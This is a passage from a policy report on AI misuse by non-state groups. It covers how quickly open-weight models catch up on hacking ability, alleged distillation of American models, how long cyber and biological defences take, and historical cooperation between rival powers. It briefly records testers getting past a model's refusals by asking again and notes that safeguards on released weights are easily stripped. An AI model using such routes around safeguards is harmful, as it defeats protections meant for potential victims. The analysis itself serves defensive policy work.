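So the quality of a fake has mattered less than who wanted to believe it and how quickly someone with authority could deny it. This supports Qi's view that deepfakes do their damage as part of a wider campaign. A group that wanted to start a war with a fake video would have to get it in front of officials before anyone checked it, which is now harder than generating it.

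### Whether any of this has destabilised a region

Non-state groups can draw powerful states into armed conflict. Yemen's Houthi movement, which Iran arms, attacked more than 100 merchant ships from November 2023 onwards and sank four. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half, and the United States bombed Yemen in 2024 and again in 2025. In January 2024, a drone from an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and two weeks later the two nuclear-armed states were firing missiles at each other.

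None of these attackers needed AI. The Houthis had Iranian missiles, and the gunmen in Kashmir had rifles. The attacks became international crises because of where they happened and whom the victims held responsible. Even modest help from AI could therefore lead to harm far beyond the attack itself if it enables a group to mount one more attack of this kind. These cases also suggest that withholding AI would leave most of the danger in place.

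The Red Sea attacks also show how unevenly the harm can fall. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Houthis had promised safe passage to Chinese and Russian ships. China still had reasons to want the attacks to stop, since much of its trade with Europe goes through the Suez Canal, but it left the fighting to others. Its position resembles that of the distant state in the restriction game, which would like order to return but does not want to help restore it.

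The cyber cases have come nowhere near this. The attack on the European Commission delayed wages and translations, and no government has publicly blamed another for it. The outcome might have been different if the target had been a power grid during a border dispute. So far, AI misuse has added to the cost of crime in many countries, but it is hard to name a region it has made unstable.

### What would change the estimate

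Some evidence would quickly raise this estimate. AISI plans to run its next version of Zero Energy from two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If models succeed from the outside, the setup error will no longer explain part of the result. Success against a human security team would be stronger evidence. Outside of tests, the estimate should rise if a criminal group uses AI to find an unknown flaw and breaks into a well-defended organisation with it, because the NCSC's cases so far involve old flaws and neglected systems. A rise in successful attacks overall would be more informative than a rise in the number that involve AI.

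In biology, a bigger laboratory trial with current models would help. Suppose AI doubled the share of novices who complete the whole workflow, from 6.6% to about 13%. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. It would be expensive, and its organisers would have to be careful about whom they trained. Finding no difference would lower the estimate considerably, but only for novices and only until the next generation of models.

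Investigators can examine the wreckage of drones used by armed groups. If they regularly found drones in the Sahel or Yemen that used onboard software to recognise targets, that would be a sign that AI had begun to matter in armed groups' attacks. For fabricated media, the sign would be a government moving troops because of a fake.

If investigators trace the Commission attack to a state, the most prominent AI-assisted attack of the autumn will no longer be a reason to worry about non-state groups. Criminals will eventually have an open-weight model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy, with no safeguards to get past. That will be a clearer test of the cyber threat. If a year then goes by without many more successful attacks, withholding such models could prevent less harm than AISI's results suggest.

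## How long a capability stays exclusive and whether defenders can use the time

Criminals may soon be able to download a model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, put the best open model six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. If that gap holds, an open model would match Astra around the middle of 2027. Withholding such models until then has some value in itself because it postpones attacks. But it makes a hospital safer in the long run only if someone uses those months to fix the hospital's systems.

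### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to train a model to the same standard with less computation. To measure how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much extra computation improves ability. They credited the frontier improvement that extra computation didn't explain to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year.

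At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in a year and $2.8 million in two. Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year. It also cites an older estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

| Assumed yearly improvement | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
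|---|---|---|
| Algorithms threefold | $33 million | $11 million |
| Algorithms sixfold | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| Algorithms sixfold, chips 1.3-fold | $13 million | $1.6 million |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on the Llama family, which would put the cost after two years between $100 million and $40,000. These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

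Recent models suggest that the computation needed to match a leading model can fall quickly. In January 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index of ability. OpenAI had released GPT-5 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation to train, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Better algorithms alone would not normally explain so large a reduction in so short a time.

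Distillation may explain some of it, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to rediscover how to produce them. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so any saving from distillation is in addition to the sixfold gain.

Models of a given ability also get smaller and cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices. DeepSeek's model got less far, however.

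A gang will care about the cost of running a model, because it can download one that somebody else has trained. The training cost still matters because it determines how many developers could publish such a model, and each of them is a possible third supplier in the restriction game.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. This method counts the open model as having caught up if its score is close enough that chance could explain the difference. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average gap is six months.

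The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, used its own set of tests and estimated a longer gap, with DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The estimates may differ partly because open developers train harder for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The longer figure is probably the better guide to misuse, because no developer has trained its model on the network an attacker wants to enter.

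| Source | Skill | Open model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The gap in hacking is about as short as the gap in general ability. It has narrowed since AISI measured it at six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. It was nearly seven months behind on the simulated networks, but AISI has fewer of those and treats them as weaker evidence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's hacking to that of a closed model from four months earlier.

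An average gap doesn't distinguish between doing something once and doing it reliably. Less than four months after Claude Mythos Preview first took over The Last Ones, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which had also done it in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. The two institutes also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the leading models did so 20 times on average.

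A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for a criminal with hundreds of poorly defended targets, provided the failures don't raise an alarm. It is much less useful to a group that wants to black out one particular city.

The gap may also widen after a sudden advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and AISI warned in July that its own figures did not predict how soon open models would catch up with it. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, the best open model on Epoch AI's index was only level with the best models of January or February, so no open model had matched Mythos four months after Mythos launched. If Astra is a similar leap, the middle of 2027 is too early to expect an open model to match it.

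There is no equally good measure for biology, and AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other skills. The general index is only weak evidence, because a model can score well on it and still be a poor laboratory adviser. Nine weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards, Alibaba published a version of Qwen3 that scores slightly higher on the index. Open models have since overtaken the mid-2025 closed models in general ability, so models that anyone can download for free can probably now give whatever help the novices in the laboratory trial got from AI.

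### How capabilities get round restrictions

Distillation works on any model that a company can query often enough, including one whose weights are secret. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and their software switched to another route whenever an American company blocked one. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

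The agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. K3 came out on 16 July, so if they are right, Moonshot collected and used the data within about five weeks of Fable 5's release. Fable 5 was switched off for about half of that time. Because of Fable 5's safeguards, K3 may have learned much about programming from it but little about attacks, which would fit K3's weak results on the Chrome flaws. Safeguards on a public model may therefore slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as their direct misuse. Staged access should slow the spread further, because Moonshot could not buy a subscription to Mythos Preview.

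In their advisory, the three agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3.

China rejected the accusation. Its commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies, but also said it was willing to discuss AI with the United States. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance", according to Chan's Associated Press report, *China hits back at US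 claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The comparison with American companies is incomplete, because Chinese developers publish their models for others to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use theirs to build competitors.

Independent evidence supports the claim that distillation is widespread. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Its importance is less clear. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, blocking distillation would lengthen the lag more than any chip rule would.

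Theft or a leak of a model's weights could remove the lag. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to researchers who asked for it, and Bernardi and colleagues note that it was on the open internet a week later. Someone with permission to have the model had leaked it. A 10% chance that a model leaks at once reduces a six-month lag only to 5.4 months on average, but a power company would have either six months to prepare or none.

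Smuggled chips shorten the lag less directly, by helping developers train models that they then publish. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Training one open model takes few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which 2,000 H100 chips could do in about 12 weeks at 40% of their rated speed. Stopping most smuggling would therefore limit how many such models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve, but it might not stop them from training any particular model.

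Criminals effectively have an unrestricted version of a model from the day its developer publishes the weights, because removing the safeguards takes almost no extra time. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### How long cyber defences take

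The American telecoms company Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% were still unfixed after a year. The figures came from organisations that scan their own systems, so others are probably slower. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, normally gives federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix such flaws.

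A six-month lag gives most well-run organisations enough time to install an existing fix, but some important organisations will still miss it. The WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had published the necessary fix.

Poor states are slower to fix software vulnerabilities, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. Security patches are usually free, but a ministry may have no list of its computers, or may run pirated software that does not update. A cyberattack in November 2022 took Vanuatu's government offline for weeks, and officials went back to paper and private email. A country in that position could easily need more than a year to reach the standard a large bank already meets.

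A six-month lag between models also doesn't give defenders six months to install a particular fix. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the source code but had not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. This work might once have taken an expert days or weeks. Users are exposed to such attacks from the time a fix is published until they install it, so a better use of the exclusive months is to shorten that interval permanently, for example by making updates automatic.

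The exclusive months are more useful for finding and repairing old flaws before attackers can look for them, but there are too few people to do this work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos. By November, open-source maintainers were known to have repaired only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Even if they made all those repairs in the seven months after the launch of Mythos Preview, repairing the rest at the same pace would take about four years. Unannounced repairs make the real time shorter, but it would have to be far shorter to fit within a lag of six to ten months.

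Open models can help defenders too. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both can be right, because Hugging Face had engineers who could deploy a new model during a break-in and very few hospitals do.

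### How long biological defences take

Screening orders for synthetic DNA needs only software, a list of dangerous sequences and someone to check the customer. Suppliers can update the software quickly. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening programs no longer recognised them. They told the suppliers in confidence, helped them write an update, and waited until 2025 to publish. The updated programs caught most of the redesigned toxins.

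Getting every supplier to screen is much slower. The leading companies began screening voluntarily in 2009. The US government published guidance in 2010, and in a 2024 framework it made screening a condition of federal research money. In May 2025 a new president ordered officials to replace that framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

Vaccines take longer still, at least for a pathogen nobody has seen before. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. At the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An international coalition of governments and foundations now aims to develop a vaccine within 100 days. Even in 100 days, an outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold if nothing else slowed it. Protective equipment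 and early detection therefore have to come first, and a government must buy the equipment and build the laboratories before an outbreak.

### Where a delay buys safety

The times below are rough, and the one for weak states is a guess.

| Defence | Time needed | Does a lag of 4 to 10 months cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an existing repair, well-run organisation | Two weeks to a few months | Mostly |
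| Installing an existing repair, weak state | Perhaps a year or more | No |
| Repairing the open-source flaws already reported | Up to four years at the present pace | No |
| Updating DNA-screening software | Months | Probably |
| Making all DNA suppliers screen | More than 15 years so far | No |
| Vaccine for a new pathogen | 11 months for Covid-19, longer in poor countries | No, and work starts after the outbreak |

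Suppose a capability would take six months to spread, and the two great powers agree to delay that by three more. An organisation that needs two months to prepare gains nothing, because it would have been ready anyway. One that needs nine months would have been exposed for three, but now has time to prepare. A vaccine programme that needs five years leaves people exposed for 51 months instead of 54.

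For hacking, a delay most helps organisations that are competent but slow, such as power companies that can switch off a system only during planned maintenance. It does little for a ministry with no security staff unless someone also sends it staff.

The three months might still be worth having in biology, since an engineered epidemic could do far more harm than a ransomware attack. But they only postpone the danger unless the five-year programme is under way, and a government can start that programme without waiting for evidence from a frontier model that it is needed. Delay is also easier to justify in biology than in software, because hospitals and vaccine makers lose little while the riskiest skills stay private, whereas software companies need hacking skills to find the flaws in their own products.

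This favours sharing with defenders as early as possible. The lag before attackers get a capability starts when the first developer reaches it, so every month a government spends vetting or arguing with allies leaves defenders a month less to use it. The 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June started two months after the first group, so if the lag is six months, they lost a third of it.

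Early access could also shorten the lag if it leads to a leak. Suppose that letting those organisations in at the start would have given them two more months but added a 10% chance that the model's weights leaked at once. The expected loss is 0.6 months, so early access is still better for them unless the chance of a leak exceeds one in three. A government should set its limit on the chance of a leak well below that, because a leak also harms other people, who may gain nothing from the early start. A hosted model makes the limit easier to meet because the partners never hold the weights.

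Open developers can give defenders a head start too. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, though anyone with the weights can remove them. Two weeks matches CISA's deadline for American agencies, but the organisations in Verizon's data took four times as long to fix half of their serious flaws. A delay of two or three months, with the model open to software companies from the first day, would give defenders time to fix many more. Z.ai would lose some customers to faster competitors, which is a reason for American and Chinese developers to adopt the same waiting period.

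## How rivals have dealt with non-state threats before

A common waiting period would require American and Chinese developers, and probably their governments, to work together against attackers while competing over almost everything else. Rivals have cooperated this way before, but usually more narrowly than the danger seemed to warrant, and several times an unrelated dispute ended the cooperation while the danger remained.

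| Cooperation | Danger | What they shared | What they withheld | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, weapon locks | Unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon | Basic technology | Advanced technology | 1961–63 |
| US and Soviet Union, Non-Proliferation Treaty | More states with nuclear weapons | The work of pressing other states to comply | Their own weapons | Since 1968 |
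| UN members, Resolution 1540 | Terrorists with weapons of mass destruction | Legal duties and help in meeting them | Power to enforce them | Since 2004 |
| US and Russia, nuclear material | Theft from Russian sites | Money, equipment, training | Weapon designs, access to some sites | 1991–2014 |
| US and China, nuclear security | Theft and nuclear terrorism | Training, measuring and accounting methods | Weapon locks | From 1984, official work now stalled |
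| US and Russia, ransomware | Gangs based in Russia | Information on suspects | Extradition | June 2021 to February 2022 |

The first two cases are the best evidence of how two hostile powers will cooperate against a threat they both fear, though neither was mainly about terrorists. The locks also guarded against a state's own officers, and the treaty targeted governments.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

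A permissive action link (PAL) is an electro-mechanical lock that prevents the use of a nuclear weapon until someone enters a code. A terrorist or a rebellious officer who seized the weapon would have trouble setting it off. States have reason to want their rivals to fit such locks, since a government might mistake an unauthorised explosion for an attack and retaliate. Harold Agnew, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this".

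American governments have not followed that advice consistently, and Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why. The usual explanations are political. Helping a new nuclear power may look like approval of its weapons, and a state with safer weapons may handle them more boldly, which is the risk compensation Stafford and colleagues found in their race model. Ding adds that the technology also matters. An engineer can explain a simple device to a rival without seeing the weapon it will go on, but a complex device depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts find hard to write down. The two sides' scientists need trust built through working together to pass on that knowledge without giving away secrets.

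Ding tests this on four cases, using interviews and archives. The United States shared basic safety and security technologies with the Soviet Union from 1961 to 1963, a period that included the Cuban missile crisis. It withheld complex technologies from China between 1990 and 1999 and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, but shared them with Russia from 1994 to 2007. Hostility alone does not explain this pattern, because the Soviet Union in 1962 was a far more dangerous enemy than China in the 1990s. The Russian case fits Ding's account well, because American and Russian weapons scientists had been visiting each other's laboratories since 1992.

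Four cases cannot fully separate the two explanations. Russia in the 1990s was also poor, in turmoil and no longer much of a competitor, so politics favoured sharing there too. In China the first obstacle seems to have been legal. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that Chinese scientists asked for PAL technology when Agnew visited their nuclear test site in the early 1980s. US Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

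The American refusal to share the locks left a danger in place. By 1994 Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked built-in protection against accidental detonation and that China relied on strict handling instead, which left the warheads exposed to accidents and terrorists. They also suspected that Russia might have helped China with the locks. If so, the refusal only delayed the transfer.

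### Collusion between superpowers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let five states keep their nuclear weapons and asked all other states to forgo them. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty's negotiation, describes American and Soviet leaders' strong shared interest in stopping the spread of these weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) describes the cooperation that followed as collusion.

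Older accounts describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, which most states accepted because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Coe and Vaynman combine the two, arguing that the treaty needed both voluntary acceptance and coercion. A few states would have built the bomb whatever the rest did, so they had to be coerced, and the superpowers could manage this only because there were so few. The superpowers also had to act together. One that disciplined its own allies while its rival did not would have carried the whole burden and left itself open to exploitation, much like a state that restricts its AI models alone. Using data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the treaty or broke it, Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier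 studies.

Scholars disagree about what brought the superpowers together. Coe and Vaynman think both had learned that allies become harder to manage once they have the bomb, as France did for Washington and China for Moscow. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti puts more weight on Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and on each superpower's ability by the 1960s to devastate the other, which gave both a reason to ease tensions in Europe. If Nuti is right, fear of third parties might not have brought the superpowers together if they had not also feared each other. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did, a question that Coe and Vaynman leave open.

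Collusion also weakened when a rival had a more urgent concern. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". American pressure did not stop altogether, and even full pressure might have failed. But Pakistan built its bomb, and Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led its enrichment work, went on to sell the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private dealers.

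### A law against proliferation to terrorists

Khan confessed on television in February 2004. In April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which forbids states to support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to make such attempts a crime, to account for and guard dangerous materials, and to control exports. The resolution's definition of a non-state actor clearly covered Khan's dealers.

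Rivals could agree on this because it required little of them. The great powers already had most of the required laws and gave up no technology. A committee collects national reports and matches states that need help with states that offer it, but it can't inspect states or punish those that do nothing. Some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were making law for the whole world. Poorer states have been slow to carry out their duties, often because they lack trained customs officers and laboratories.

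The arrangement has lasted, however. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council extended the committee's mandate by ten years, and Russia did not use its veto. It is hard to say how many plots the resolution has prevented, since there is no record of the smugglers who gave up because of a new export law.

### Guarding Russia's uranium

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its nuclear material lay in hundreds of buildings whose guards often went unpaid. Some of it got out, and in December 1994 Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a parked car in Prague.

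The US Congress began paying for better nuclear security in Russia in 1991. The money bought fences, detectors and computerised inventories for Russian sites, and scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories installed equipment together. Under a separate deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. The deliveries ended on schedule in 2013.

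The two sides found ways to work around secrecy. Russia would not let Americans into some of its most sensitive buildings, so at certain sites the Americans accepted photographs and videos as proof that the work they had paid for was complete. They could be fairly confident of the results because Russia wanted its uranium secured again as much as they did.

The cooperation survived serious disputes over Kosovo in 1999 and Georgia in 2008, but not the annexation of Crimea. In December 2014, nine months after the annexation, Russian officials told the Americans they would accept no more help protecting the country's main stockpiles. By then Russia could afford its own guards and resented being treated as a country that needed help. Most of the fences and detectors were already in place, but the Americans could no longer check whether anyone was maintaining them.

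### American and Chinese laboratories

The United States started earlier with China but achieved less. The Energy Department began training Chinese specialists to measure and track nuclear material in 1984. Ten years later, Hecker and others persuaded Washington to approve exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories, hoping that joint scientific research would build enough trust to discuss the safety of the weapons. The State Department restricted the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Many officials feared espionage, and that China might pass what it learned to Pakistan or North Korea, which is the same objection critics now make to sharing AI.

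The exchange peaked in June 1998, when the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and inventories into one system for protecting nuclear material. It stopped after a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China in 1999 of having stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. A panel that reviewed the damage for the head of the CIA agreed that China had obtained secret information by spying, but judged that China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel advised against ending scientific contacts, but almost nobody took its advice.

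A few years later, both sides wanted to resume the programme. The general in charge of China's weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. According to Hecker, officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed it.

Civilian institutes continued to cooperate. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radioactive sources from 13 sites. Hecker's Chinese colleagues had first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and they changed their minds only after several visits and workshops. In the restriction game, Hecker was using case studies instead of concessions to raise China's estimate of *h*, the harm it expected from attackers.

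In 2011 the United States and China agreed to build a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, which opened in March 2016. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 and discussed, among other topics, using AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites.

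Whether the United States lost more than it gained depends partly on what China learned. Hecker believes the Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how Americans organise research, and that China later rebuilt its weapons academy on the American model. Knowledge of how to organise research is hard to withhold from visitors and stays useful much longer than a stolen blueprint. The academy also tested a more advanced type of warhead during the week Hecker's delegation spent there in October 1994, without telling its guests. Hecker, who helped to create the exchanges, still defends them.

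Yanliang Pan notes in the *Foreign Service Journal* that the Americans also learned from visits to the Chinese test site, which gave them details of its geology and tunnels that later helped them estimate the power of Chinese weapons. In 1996, after a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets that could be used to enrich uranium, Washington made stricter export controls a condition of nuclear trade and then helped China design them. Pan writes that, as an unintended result, Beijing now uses that system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

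### Warnings about terrorists

Rivals also warn each other about specific plots and lose little by doing so. Since 2015, American intelligence agencies have had a formal duty to warn intended victims of threats to their lives, whatever their nationality. In December 2017, a tip from the CIA helped Russia arrest a group planning to attack St Petersburg, and President Putin called President Trump to thank him.

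The United States still warned Russia about terrorist threats after the invasion of Ukraine. In early March 2024 it told Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, and the US embassy there publicly advised Americans to avoid concerts. Putin dismissed such public warnings as blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city, and Islamic State claimed responsibility.

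Warnings can fail for lack of information as well as from distrust. In 2011 Russia asked the FBI to look into Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an immigrant living near Boston. The FBI interviewed him, found no link to terrorism and asked Russia for more information, but received no reply. Two years later Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. Russia may have had little more to offer, or may not have wanted to reveal how it got its information.

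Rivals also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2002 the United States listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, as a terrorist organisation, as China had wanted. It took the group off one of its main lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. By then it was accusing Beijing of using terrorism as an excuse to repress Uyghurs in general. A Chinese request for data on "terrorists" who misuse an American model would raise the same suspicion. Rivals would find it easier to agree on a list of acts, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, than on a list of groups.

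### Ransomware before the invasion

Russia had long tolerated ransomware gangs that left Russians alone. Some gangs wrote their programs to shut down on any computer set to Russian, so they did almost no harm at home and Moscow had little reason to act. Russia was like the distant state in the restriction game, except that the attackers lived there.

After the attack on Colonial Pipeline, President Biden raised such attacks with Putin at a summit in Geneva in June 2021 and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. Officials from the two countries began to meet, and the Americans passed on information about suspects. There were no visible results until 14 January 2022, when Russia's security service announced that, at the request of the United States, it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 members of the gang REvil and seized more than 426 million roubles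 and 20 expensive cars. An American official said that one of the men arrested was responsible for the pipeline attack.

The raids came while Russian troops were gathering on Ukraine's border, and on the same day hackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites. Moscow may have meant the raids to show how it could help if Washington were more accommodating about Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February, and in April a Russian official said the Americans had closed the channel. Russian courts later convicted eight of the men, mainly of offences involving stolen payment cards, and released four of them in 2025 because of time already served.

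Still, the raids showed that a government that shelters hackers can often find them within weeks once it wants to. Better evidence about the gangs was useful, but Moscow had lacked a reason to act on it, and it had one only while the two governments had something to offer each other.

### Whether a state would arm terrorists on purpose

A state might go beyond tolerating attackers and arm them. Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that no government would give terrorists a nuclear bomb, because it could not expect to remain anonymous. A leader who did not care about retaliation could launch the weapon directly, so using terrorists makes sense only for a leader who hopes to avoid being identified.

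Lieber and Press draw their evidence from past attacks. Investigators identified the group behind 73% of high-casualty terrorist attacks, and behind 97% of those that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. The more people an attack kills, the harder states work to find the culprit. They think tracing the group to its sponsor would be simple, because most groups have only one or two sponsors and a government would entrust a bomb only to a group it knew well. In 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. Washington put North Korea back on its list of sponsors in 2017. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that attribution mostly comes from intercepted calls, informers and tips from allies, and much less from the chemistry of the bomb.

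Those everyday methods would still work against people who use AI, but several other parts of the argument would not hold. Thousands of people can download a capable open model, so the list of suspects is no longer short. A sponsor needs less trust in its proxy because it is not risking its own survival. Many AI-enabled attacks would kill nobody, and investigators put less effort into those. An attacker's skill is also becoming weaker evidence that a government was involved. Attacks that use hosted models are easier to trace because the company has a record of what the attacker asked, but a sponsor who wanted to stay hidden would avoid those models.

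Punishment matters as much as detection. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to the sponsor. If exposure would bring retaliation that does the sponsor 1,000 in harm, as after a nuclear attack, a 1% chance of being found out is enough to cancel the gain. If the attack only closes a port for a week and exposure would bring sanctions that do 12 in harm, the chance has to exceed 83%. Deterrence could therefore still work for the worst attacks if sponsors became much harder to identify, but fail for ordinary ones even if investigators usually identify the sponsor.

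The history of conventional weapons supports this. Iran was widely known to arm the Houthis, yet American strikes hit the group instead of Iran, which went on supplying it. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people, investigators took almost three years to charge two Libyans, and Libya was punished with sanctions. In this respect, an AI model that helps a proxy hack a power company would probably be closer to a missile than to a nuclear bomb, while one that helps it start an epidemic might be closer to the bomb.

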